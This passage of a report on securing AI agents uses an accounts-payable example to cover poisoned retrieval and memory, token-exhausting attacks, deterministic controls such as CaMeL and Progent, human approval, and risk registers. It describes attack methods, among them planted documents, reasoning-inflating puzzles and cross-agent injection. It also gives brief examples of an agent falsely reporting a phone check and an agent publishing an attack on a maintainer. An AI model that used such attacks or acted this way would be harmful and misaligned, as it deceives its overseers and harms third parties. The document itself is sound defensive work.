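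| Expiry | Limits how long it lasts | The same |
| Tracing and removal | Ends further use after discovery | The same |

**Write permissions** would have prevented the pallet loss most directly. The company could let only its contracts staff add documents to the index that the agent searches for agreed prices, and keep suppliers' attachments in a separate index. Ordinary code can enforce this without checking whether a document is true. These permissions would not stop a dishonest member of the contracts staff or a thief using a contracts clerk's account.

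Memory is harder to protect in this way, because the agent has to write to it. The company can still restrict what the agent saves. For example, a form with fields only for the supplier, invoice number and price difference leaves no room for a note about skipping checks. The price field could still hold a false price, so code should fill in the fields from the company's own records where possible.

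A **provenance record** shows who supplied each item, when, and by what route. Software should create the record and store it separately from the text, because an attacker can write "approved by the legal department" in a document. The search can then exclude unsigned attachments when the question is about an agreed price. Dash and colleagues recommend similar records for memory, so that a program can give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or set them aside. Provenance does not show whether a statement is true, and a contract from the right department can still contain a false price.

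**Limiting retrieval to the user's rights** means that the program drops any document the user is not allowed to open. This mainly protects confidential information, but it also prevents a false document in one employee's private folder from misleading colleagues. It does little for an agent that searches under its own account with access to everything, a common shortcut for agents that work without a user present.

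**Agreement across sources** is a useful check only if the sources are independent. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. In tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 31%. Five passages planted by one attacker will agree with each other, so the program should count origins instead of passages. For the pallet price, it could compare the signed contract with the purchase order that the company's own buyer wrote, and send any difference to a person.

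Reading documents separately also disrupts the attack in *InceptionRAG*, which proposes a defence of this kind. The drawback is that some legitimate questions can only be answered by combining documents, for example when one gives a price and another gives a discount.

**Expiry** removes outdated genuine documents and shortens the life of planted ones. If the false amendment dropped out of the index after 13 weeks, the loss would be $3,640 instead of $14,560, provided nobody planted it again. The expiry date should come from the company's records, not from the document's text. Kumar and Sahaym describe one attack that presents its false answer as the latest data and another that adds timestamps, so a rule that favors the newest document could help the attacker. When the agent rewrites an old note, the new version should keep the old expiry date, or repeated rewrites could keep a false note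 from ever expiring.

**Tracing and removal** have to cover everything the agent derived from the planted item. In the tests with refined texts, Yang and colleagues found that planted material often spread into new or rewritten entries. These entries were present in 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved any planted material, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original would have left the attack in place in those tasks.

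To make full removal possible, the program can save, with every new note or summary, the reference numbers of all the items in the context when the agent wrote it. Staff who find the false amendment can then use those numbers to trace the notes that may depend on it, as well as later notes and sub-agents' answers. This will also catch notes that the amendment didn't affect, because a context may hold 30 items of which only one affected the note. It seems best to set all the linked entries aside first, then rebuild the useful ones from clean sources. If the program also saves the reference numbers with each payment, staff can see which invoices the agent paid with the false price in its context and try to recover the money.

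## Unbounded resource use

An agent's resource use is unbounded when no enforced limit applies to the tokens, computing time, money or outside services it uses. Heavy use alone doesn't count, and a $200 run may be good value if the company expected the cost and its software would have stopped the agent at $250.

### What can run out

| Harm | What happens | Example in accounts payable |
| --- | --- | --- |
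| Denial of service | The agent stops, or becomes too slow to be useful | One huge attachment occupies the agent while other invoices wait |
| Denial of wallet | The agent keeps running and the bill grows | The agent rereads the attachment all weekend at the company's expense |
| Exhaustion of an outside service | The agent's calls overload or use up something that belongs to somebody else | The agent looks up one tax number thousands of times in a small public register |

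*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "denial of wallet" to a 2021 paper on serverless computing, where a cloud provider charges customers for what their programs use. An attacker can run up a customer's bill by sending cheap requests that trigger expensive work.

One of these harms can lead to another. A spending cap ends a denial of wallet by stopping the agent, but this causes a denial of service. The public register might also block the company's address after too many lookups, which would stop the agent too. If the lookups are free, the excess wouldn't show up on the company's bill.

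### Why cost grows faster than steps

The program typically resends the whole history at every step. Suppose the context starts at *c* tokens and each step adds *d* tokens of output and tool results. The input at step *k* is then *c* + (*k* − 1)*d*, and the total input over *n* steps is

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With *c* = 5,000 and *d* = 2,000, a run of 20 steps uses 480,000 input tokens, and a run of 200 steps uses 40.8 million, or 85 times as many.

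According to *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.5 Pro is one of the most expensive models, at $60 per million input tokens. At that price, the short run costs $28.80 and the long run costs $2,448, before any charge for output. At an assumed price of $3 per million, they cost $1.44 and $122.40.

A large tool result also uses more tokens the earlier it enters the context. If a 10,000-token attachment enters at step 2 of a 200-step run, the program sends it to the model 198 times, which adds almost 2 million tokens.

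Developers can reduce this growth in several ways:

- **Caching.** The provider stores its processing of the text that hasn't changed and charges less for repeating it. If repeated text costs a tenth of the usual price, the 200-step run costs about a ninth as much as before. It still costs 51 times as much as the 20-step run.
- **Context limits.** If the program drops the oldest text once the context reaches 100,000 tokens, the 200-step run uses about 17.7 million tokens. Each later step then costs the same, but the agent may lose information it needs.
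- **Summarising.** The program replaces old tool results with short summaries, so *d* becomes smaller.

Zhang and colleagues compared keeping, deleting and summarising old tool results, using models from two providers. On one set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On another set, the agent needed earlier results. It finished only 2 of 12 tasks with each provider when those results were deleted, but 10 with one provider and 11 with the other when they were summarised. Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

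### When agents create agents

Splitting a job among sub-agents can reduce the number of input tokens it uses, because each sub-agent starts with a short history. Ten sub-agents that take 20 steps each use 4.8 million input tokens in total, plus whatever the main agent uses, compared with 40.8 million for one agent that takes 200 steps.

The saving disappears if sub-agents can create more sub-agents. If each agent creates *b* others, and this continues for *h* generations, the total number of agents is

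1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b<sup>h</sup>*

If an agent starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, there are 121 agents after four generations of sub-agents, including the original. At 20 steps each, they use 58 million tokens in total, even though no agent has exceeded a 20-step limit.

A shared budget can fail too if several sub-agents check it at the same time. With $1 left, two of them might both see $1 and each spend 90 cents. Khan (2026) reproduced this fault in *Token Budgets*, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. When the program let only one agent at a time check and reserve money, the agents did not overspend in any of 30 runs.

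### Faults without an attacker

In the endless-replanning scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a small coordination flaw strains the system without any attacker. As parts of the system fail, agents invent outputs that other agents accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, and the tool's instructions spread to other agents and expose sensitive documents. A limit on replanning could have stopped this sequence before it caused any loss beyond computing time.

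Models can also waste computation on ordinary problems. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reviews research that found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, tend to repeat themselves without making progress when a question lacks a necessary fact. An invoice with no order number might have a similar effect on the accounts-payable agent. Other research found that coding agents sometimes kept reasoning about what might happen when they could have tried something and checked the result.

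The best public record of real bills is Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns, taken from the public issue pages of 21 projects for building agents. The largest, reported by a single user, was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days because of a fault in the process that summarises a coding agent's history to save tokens. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's wider set of 110 entries, which also includes missing features and requests for them.

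Khan selected projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are. It also omits closed products, where companies may have kept larger bills private. Its categories cover faults rather than attacks. It is hard to find well-sourced cases in which an attacker used a company's agent to run up a large bill or cause a long outage, and most of the evidence about attacks comes from experiments.

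A fault and an attack can produce identical bills. Replaying the job without the suspicious document or tool may show what caused the loop, but not whether someone planted it deliberately. The difference affects the likelihood recorded in a risk register, because an attacker who finds an expensive input can send it repeatedly.

### Attacks that lengthen the work

Early attacks of this kind, often called sponge attacks, used inputs meant to consume computing time or energy. Kumar and colleagues note that these attacks on machine-learning models were not designed to keep the output correct. Later attacks made chatbots write very long answers, which users could easily notice.

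The OverThink attack is harder to notice because the extra work happens in the model's reasoning, which providers often hide. The attacker places an unrelated puzzle in a web page or file that the model will read, with a plausible reason to solve it. The model uses tokens on the puzzle and then answers the user's question, usually as accurately as it would have without the puzzle.

A Sudoku can drive up a model's token use more than problems people find harder. Across three models, a Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps they can check, because each mistake makes them try again.

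Attacks through tools can continue for many steps. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool server that reports that the job is still in progress and requests another call containing a long list. It releases the real result only after several rounds. Zhang and colleagues used a tool that pads its results with bulky text and suggests a further call, so the agent has to process the padding again at every later step.

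| Test | Measure | Normal | Under attack | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues: o1, questions about recent facts | Reasoning tokens per question | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| Same model, questions about supplied passages | Reasoning tokens per question | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| Same attack, OpenCode coding agent | Reasoning tokens per task | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 times |
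| Zhou and colleagues: Mistral Large | Output tokens per request | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times |
| Same attack, Llama 3.3 | Output tokens per request | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times |
| Zhang and colleagues: costliest sessions | List price | $0.025 | $3.40 | 136 times |

The multiples can misrepresent the cost. The attack on o1 produced 13 times the normal reasoning in one test and 46 times in the other, but the attacked model wrote roughly 7,000 tokens in both. The second multiple is higher mainly because the normal answers in that test needed so little reasoning. At $10 per million output tokens, 7,440 tokens cost about 7 cents, and at GPT-5.5 Pro's price of $270 per million, they cost $2.

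Zhang and colleagues also report a session whose total input was 14,293 times the input of its first call. Ordinary agents also have ratios well above one, though, and the harmless 20-step run described earlier has a ratio of 96. The dollar figures are more useful to a company. If a compromised tool caused a $3.40 session for each of the accounts-payable agent's 400 daily emails, the company would lose $1,360 a day.

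Laboratory conditions may have favoured the attackers. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator and tasks that needed only one tool. Zhang and colleagues cite a test on a more realistic installation of the agent OpenClaw, where a malicious add-on increased token use only six- or sevenfold.

Newer models are not clearly more resistant. Under the OverThink attack, Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though some of the difference may be because newer models reason more in general. Three commercial and open-source detectors also failed to flag the attack, probably because the attack's puzzles contain nothing that looks harmful.

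As well as raising the bill, an attack can slow the work of other users who share the same computers. When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary work alongside their attack, that work slowed to about half its usual speed. An organisation that hosts its own model could therefore suffer a denial of service even though it pays no per-token fees.

### Limits that the model can't raise

The program around the model can count steps, tokens and money spent, and stop the agent when any of them reaches a limit, but no single limit covers every kind of excessive use.

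| Limit | What it stops | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps per run | Endless loops | One very expensive step |
| Time per run | A run that hangs or continues overnight | Many fast calls at once |
| Spending per run | Any mixture of long contexts, long outputs and many steps | Free calls to outside services |
| Number and generations of sub-agents | Uncontrolled spawning | One agent that runs for too long |
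| Requests and spending per user | One person using everyone's share | An attacker with many accounts |
| Calls to each outside service | Overloading somebody else's system | Waste inside the company |

Step limits are a poor substitute for spending limits. In Khan's tests, agents with only a step limit spent up to 14 times the amount of a small dollar cap. In one entry in the catalogue, a single model call used up to 2 million tokens, which a step limit would have counted as one step.

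A spending limit works best when the program checks it before each call. The program can add the cost of the input to the cost of the longest output it allows, and refuse the call if the total exceeds the remaining budget. Suppose a run has 50 cents left, and the next call has 100,000 input tokens at $3 per million and up to 16,000 output tokens at $15 per million. The call could cost 54 cents, so the program refuses it, whereas a program that checks spending only after each call would let it through.

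A program that checks costs in advance may reject calls that its budget would have covered, because Khan's default estimates set aside four to six times what calls actually cost. Khan also warns that providers may charge for hidden reasoning tokens that an output limit doesn't cover. For a reasoning model, the developer should therefore also use the provider's limit on reasoning, and set it based on the user's request instead of documents an attacker can edit.

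A limit on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. With a $2 cap per email, 400 emails a day could still cost $800, and an attacker could send more. The company also needs a daily cap, preferably backed by a cap on its account with the provider. Zhang and colleagues recommend that when several limits overlap, the tightest should always apply, and that nobody should be able to raise a limit set by someone with more authority.

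Loop detection can stop many runs before they reach these caps. The simplest version checks for repeated tool calls, such as three identical searches with identical results, but an attacker can evade it by varying the wording or alternating between tools. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that stops an agent when its context grows unusually fast. It wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. The researchers built seven cost patterns to test their limits against this kind of evasion. With all the limits switched on, the $0.10 spending cap held the most expensive pattern to $0.105 without having to detect the attack.

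### Stopping halfway through a task

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also cause a loss. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reaches its spending cap just after the program has scheduled the $7,840 payment, but before the agent has saved a note about it. If a clerk restarts the job from the beginning, the agent may pay the supplier twice.

The program can reduce this risk by recording every completed tool call outside the model's context and loading that record when the job restarts. It should also attach the invoice number to each payment, so the payment service can refuse a second payment for the same invoice. The program should stop between tool calls where possible, because interrupting a call may leave it unclear whether the action happened.

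A warning threshold below the hard limit is also useful. At 80% of the budget, for example, the program could stop offering the agent new searches and tell it to finish or hand over the task. At 100%, ordinary code should list the completed and unfinished actions for a clerk, since there may be no money left for the model to write a summary. Developers may have to build this themselves. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's agent toolkit on what happens at its step limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

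### Long tasks with a good reason

Developers sometimes object that hard limits stop the long jobs for which an agent is most useful, and there is good evidence for this. When Zhang and colleagues limited an agent to five consecutive tool-using turns, the limit interrupted all 60 of their legitimate jobs, which needed 8 to 12 steps.

A follow-up experiment tested a budget that grows as the agent makes progress. Each job started with a limit of 10 cents, which the program raised to 13 and later 16 cents when ordinary code confirmed that the agent had reached a milestone. Reports of progress from the model or a tool did not count. The agent finished 22 of 24 jobs, compared with 13 of 24 under a fixed 10-cent limit. The average run cost 11.3 cents instead of 9.9, but because more runs succeeded, each finished job cost roughly 12 cents instead of 18.

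The comparison used only one model. The growing budget also had a higher ceiling, so agents with a fixed $0.16 limit might have finished as many jobs. However, a run that got stuck at the beginning could spend the whole $0.16 under the fixed limit, while the growing budget would stop it at about $0.10.

For accounts payable, code could release more of the agent's budget after the invoice matches a purchase order, and again after a clerk confirms the account number. Research is harder to divide into stages because a program can't easily tell whether another hour of reading was useful, so a person could approve extensions instead. The company can base the starting limit on the costs of past successful jobs, with some room for unusual ones, and revise it when the provider changes its prices or the model.

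### Whether the model is to blame

With a tested spending cap, the size of the bill depends almost entirely on the agent's design. Many faults in Khan's catalogue were also ordinary bugs, and developers fixed some of them within a day or two.

But the cap doesn't make the model finish its work. An attacker who can make every run use up its budget can still prevent the company from paying its suppliers, and raising the cap would only let the attacker waste more. How often such attacks succeed depends partly on whether the model keeps working on irrelevant puzzles or accepts a tool's endless requests for another call.

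The company should therefore record two events. The first is a bill above the daily limit. It belongs to the agent layer, and the company can bring its likelihood close to zero by enforcing and testing the limit. The second is a day on which the agent uses up its budget and leaves invoices unpaid. This event has a cause in the model layer, so the company needs to keep estimating its likelihood and have clerks who can process the urgent invoices by hand.

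## Controls outside the model

Developers can use ordinary code to cap spending and to limit payments, emails and file changes. Security engineers call these limits deterministic controls, meaning that their results don't depend on a model's judgement.

### The argument for outside limits

The case for relying on these controls has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker or an honest mistake may mislead the model.
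2. The harm a misled model can do depends on its tools and permissions.
3. Ordinary software can limit both.
4. The company should therefore assume that something has misled the model, and limit the harm that could follow.

The first premise is well supported, since no published test shows a model withstanding an attacker who can keep adapting. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) also consider general-purpose agents unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models.

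The second premise holds only if "tools and permissions" covers everything the agent can reach. A clerk may act on an agent's false summary even if the agent calls no tool, and in the EchoLeak attack the software loaded a web address that the model had merely written. An agent can gain permissions nobody gave it, for instance by finding a password in an old email.

The third premise is the weakest. Code can check a payment against a limit, but it can't tell who owns a bank account. Similarly, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. The argument therefore shows that losses can be capped, but not that they can be eliminated.

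Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a useful rule of thumb for finding that ceiling. A model's mistake or a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it can do for its user. The accounts-payable agent could therefore send $10,000 to a stranger 400 times a day.

### Four simple rules

**Least privilege** means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The accounts-payable agent needs access to only one mailbox and permission to pay only the accounts listed in a supplier file that staff maintain.

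**Privilege-dropping** changes permissions during the task. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) states that when a model reads untrusted data, its privileges should fall to those of the data's source. The program then no longer has to work out which text caused a tool call, the difficulty that made agents confused deputies. For example, after an agent opens a supplier's email, it has only the supplier's rights. The supplier may submit an invoice and ask about its own payments but may not pay itself, so a separate process that never reads the email has to release the money.

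The published test of this design gives little evidence of how much the rule helps, because every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off. The attacks combined each of 21 ordinary tasks with each of 5 attack goals.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", popularised a rule against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) calls this combination the **lethal trifecta** and counts any web request as communication, even one that loads an image. The accounts-payable agent has all three. But the rule addresses data theft, and an agent with no access to private documents could still send money to a thief.

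Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case as well. Under the **Rule of Two**, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, either from a person or from another reliable check.

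| Rule | Change to the accounts-payable agent | Work it can no longer do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least privilege | It uses one mailbox and pays only accounts in the supplier file | Pay a new supplier, or an old supplier's new account, before staff update the file |
| Privilege-dropping | After opening a supplier's email, it has only that supplier's rights | Schedule a payment in the same session |
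| Lethal trifecta | It loses outgoing email | Query the $280 difference with the supplier |
| Rule of Two, no untrusted input | It reads only invoices that staff have typed in | Process the 400 daily emails |
| Rule of Two, no sensitive systems | It answers emails without access to contracts or payments | Check a price or pay anyone |
| Rule of Two, no independent action | It drafts payments and emails for a clerk to approve | Finish an invoice without a person |

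Meta allows an agent to switch between permitted pairs during a session, provided an attack can't complete the chain. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. A new session also resets the count, but only if no saved notes carry over untrusted content.

Meta also warns that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, so a company still needs least privilege.

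### Six ways to divide the work

A company can keep the agent more useful by splitting the job into parts with different access. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | Use in accounts payable | What an attacker can still do |
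| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A supplier's question leads to a standard payment-status reply | Trigger the wrong item on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | "Read invoice, find contract, pay" | Change the amount or account number |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | One model per email answers whether it contains an invoice | Get a false yes or no |
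| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | The planner handles "the account number" without seeing it | Supply a false number |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program for the task, and software runs it | A short payment program | Supply false values to the program |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | A supplier's chat message becomes a database query, then disappears | Influence the query itself |

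In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among some files and email them to the accounting department. If a single agent reads everything, instructions in one malicious file could make it send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, the worst that file can do is get itself mistaken for an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by writing a fake invoice.

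### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. For the accounts-payable agent, the planning model might write this simplified program:

```
email   = read_email(newest)
invoice = extract("supplier, price, total, account", email)
terms   = search_contracts(invoice.supplier)
agreed  = extract("agreed price", terms)
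if invoice.price == agreed:
    pay(invoice.account, invoice.total)
else:
    send_email(invoice.supplier, "Please correct the price.")
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process, which would run as follows here:

1. The planning model receives the company's request and writes the program. It never sees the email or the contract.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
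3. At each "extract" line, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns only the values requested.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their labels. It then allows or refuses the call.

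An instruction in the email can't add a step that forwards the contracts to a stranger, because the program is already complete. The email can still affect which of the two branches runs, and it supplies the account number. The policy has to check that number, for example by refusing any payment to an account taken from an email unless the account matches the supplier file.

In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues published *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a good test of CaMeL. They adapted the AgentDojo benchmark so that a main agent hands work to specialised sub-agents, and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models with the data policies switched off.

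| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The attacks were not adaptive, so the zero for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL is weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. CaMeL's figures are more trustworthy because its design protects against added steps regardless of how a model reacts to particular wording.

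The few attacks that succeeded exploited how agents pass text to one another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. An instruction planted in the applicant database couldn't affect the agent that read it, but the main agent pasted the resulting summary into its request to a sub-agent that sends messages. The sub-agent trusted the whole request, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, and no attack succeeded after that. A company that buys several agents should ask how they pass text to one another, even if each is secure on its own.

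The labels can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a flaw, acknowledged by Peters-Gill and colleagues, in which CaMeL's interpreter can keep treating a value as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. The flaw is in the application layer, and engineers can fix it.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software maps all the routes the program could take, then tests each one against rules about order, such as "never pay before a clerk confirms the account". If a route breaks a rule, the planning model receives that route as an example and tries again. This catches bad plans before they can do harm, but the method simplifies loops and may reject some safe plans.

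### Labels in Microsoft's products

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around an interpreter. FIDES, a lighter design from Microsoft researchers, can keep the usual agent loop and label the whole context. *SPA* (2026) explains that the program combines the labels of everything the model has read and blocks any tool call that the combined label doesn't permit.

*APPA* (2026), a related design, gives the calculation in a compact form. If one text has permitted readers *R* and trust level *t*, and another has *R*′ and *t*′, a context that holds both has the label

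(*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

When an agent combines two texts, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted text. For example, suppose only the company and the supplier concerned may read each supplier's contract. Once the accounts-payable agent has read the contracts of suppliers A and B, only the company may read its output, so the program blocks an email to either supplier.

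Microsoft now ships this design in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on a public website, and one report contains an instruction to publish a file of passwords. The agent can read the report and open the file. But the file's "private" label then applies to the whole context, so the program blocks the agent's public comment or asks a person to approve it.

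GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for the same labels, though not for all tools. The feature is off by default in both products, and Agent Framework treats any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label the email tool therefore loses the protection without warning.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared a written warning to the model with a similar policy, which blocked outgoing email once both untrusted and sensitive text had entered the context. All 5 attacks succeeded with only the warning, and none of the 5 succeeded with the policy. Five trials would be far too few to measure how a model tends to behave, but code enforces the block, so the main uncertainty is whether the developers labelled everything correctly.

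Restrictions build up as the agent reads more, as with the session labels for supplier contracts. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which inputs affected a model's output, so the program has to assume that all of them did.

### Rules for each tool call

A policy language lets a company set precise limits on which tools an agent can use and on the details of each call. With Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a rule might allow payments only to accounts in the supplier file and only up to $10,000. The software blocks any call that no rule allows.

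Writing rules for every possible task would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then compares the old and new rules. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but someone must approve any that add permissions. A planted instruction could fool the model that drafts the rules, but it couldn't add a permission without approval.

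On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. A second benchmark showed a similar drop, to 3.9% from 70.3%, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, though, the system approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore came largely from a language model drafting sensible rules, which is encouraging but doesn't provide the guarantee that the approval step does. When a person reviewed the first rules and every addition, no attack succeeded.

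*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because planted text might lead it to loosen its own rules. The approval step addresses most of this objection if the approver pays attention. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which should make that easier.

### Human approval

Many of these designs send the hardest decisions to a person. Human approval, like any other control, sometimes fails.

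Anthropic has published data on its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran a test with dangerous commands, which Hyrax, a software company's site, describes:

| Who checked | Dangerous commands blocked, of 1,053 | Share |
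| --- | --- | --- |
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's classifier, a model that checks each action | 937 | 89% |

The testers blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A clerk who had to approve all 400 of the accounts-payable agent's daily emails over an eight-hour day would pass her fiftieth in about an hour.

The 13.6% result is a good reason not to assume that a person will catch nearly everything. But the company shouldn't copy the figure into its risk register, because it comes from software developers checking commands, not clerks checking payments, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can run with fewer interruptions.

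In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default on several subscription plans. It may well be better than a tired person at reviewing commands, but it is another model that an attacker can try to fool, and it let through 116 dangerous commands. Willison calls even 95% detection a failing grade in web security. A classifier can replace routine approvals, but not the limits that ordinary code enforces.

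The content of an approval request matters as much as its frequency. "Pay the packaging supplier $7,840?" gives a clerk almost nothing to check. A better request would show that the account number came from today's email and differs from the one on file. Ordinary code should generate this message from the company's records, because a misled model might write a reassuring one. The clerk then needs to phone the supplier to confirm the new account.

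Asking less often probably helps too. If 2% of invoices contained a new account number and the program asked only about those, the clerk would get 8 requests a day instead of 400. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. People may read plans more carefully, or the plans may need more changes, but one plan seems easier to review well than fifty separate steps.

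### The cost in usefulness

The main objection to these limits is that they take away the flexibility that makes an agent worth having, since ordinary software can already carry out a fixed sequence of steps.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. If 13.4% of the accounts-payable agent's emails failed for the same reasons, clerks would have about 54 more emails to handle each day.

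Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can try another tool when it gets an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the routes in its program. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the main program continued without detecting the substitution.

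Separating planning from data limits an agent most when its task is to follow instructions in outside text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit of such designs. If a supplier asks the company to submit a tax form through a new website, no program written beforehand will include the right steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about agents that have to follow outside documentation.

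Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose giving up on agents that can do anything and asking which useful agents a company can build safely now. This approach suits accounts payable, where nearly every invoice goes through the same few steps, but it suits open-ended research or programming much less well, because the agent discovers most of the steps as it works.

Limits can also give an agent more freedom, because a company that trusts the limits can drop other checks. Microsoft's labels let its coding agent work without interruption as long as it handles only public or only private material. Progent lost little usefulness in tests, though its guarantees are weaker. The benchmarks and models differ, so these results don't show which design is better. To compare designs, a company should run its own past invoices through each one and count how many the agent finishes.

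### False data inside a permitted action

None of these designs can verify that a permitted action is based on true information. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to the boss. Text planted in the calendar can still change the content of the email, though not its recipient. Similarly, an accounts payable program that was executed perfectly would still pay the false $29 pallet price from the planted amendment.

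An agent that operates a screen is even harder to limit. Code can check the amount and recipient passed to a payment tool, but a mouse click might open a menu or send money, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that this makes policies difficult to apply, so a company should prefer a dedicated payment tool to an agent that clicks through the bank's website.

The supplier file is another weak point. If a thief persuades a clerk to enter a new account number in the file, the payment will pass every control that relies on it. Code can still limit the loss by capping the total paid to each supplier at the value of its open purchase orders. If the packaging supplier has one open order for $7,840, a thief who gets past every other control can take at most $7,840 in total.

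## What a register entry for an agent should contain

Suppose the accounts-payable company writes "prompt injection: high" in its risk register. The entry names a technique but no event, consequence or owner. "High" could refer to likelihood or impact. The finance team might picture a payment to a thief, while the IT team pictures a leaked contract. The entry also can't show improvement. If the company restricts payments to accounts in the supplier file, a planted instruction becomes much less useful to a thief, but the entry stays "high" because the model is just as easy to fool.

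### One scenario in five parts

A better entry describes a single scenario.

| Part | Question it answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Who or what starts it? | A thief controls a supplier's mailbox |
| Failure | What goes wrong inside the agent? | The model follows planted text in an email and reports a phone check that nobody made |
| Action | What does the agent then do? | It gets a clerk to change the supplier file, then pays the new account |
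| Consequence | What does that cost? | The company loses up to $10,000 per payment and still owes the supplier |
| Affected party | Who bears the harm? | The company, and the supplier while it waits for its money |

The failure and the action need separate lines because different controls stop them. A detector might stop the model from following the planted text, while the phone check prevents the payment even if the model has followed it. The affected party needs a line because the harm may never appear in the company's accounts. For example, when an agent published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer, the maintainer bore the harm.

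*For Governance Teams*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), similarly tells organisations to rewrite general risks for their own setting. In one example, a US financial firm rewrites "executing unauthorised transactions" as unauthorised securities trades, and lists the rules those trades would break and the reports the firm would have to make.

### Extra fields for an agent

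An ordinary entry has no room for several facts that can change an agent's risk.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer | Model, agent or application | A repair can close an application entry, but a model entry stays open |
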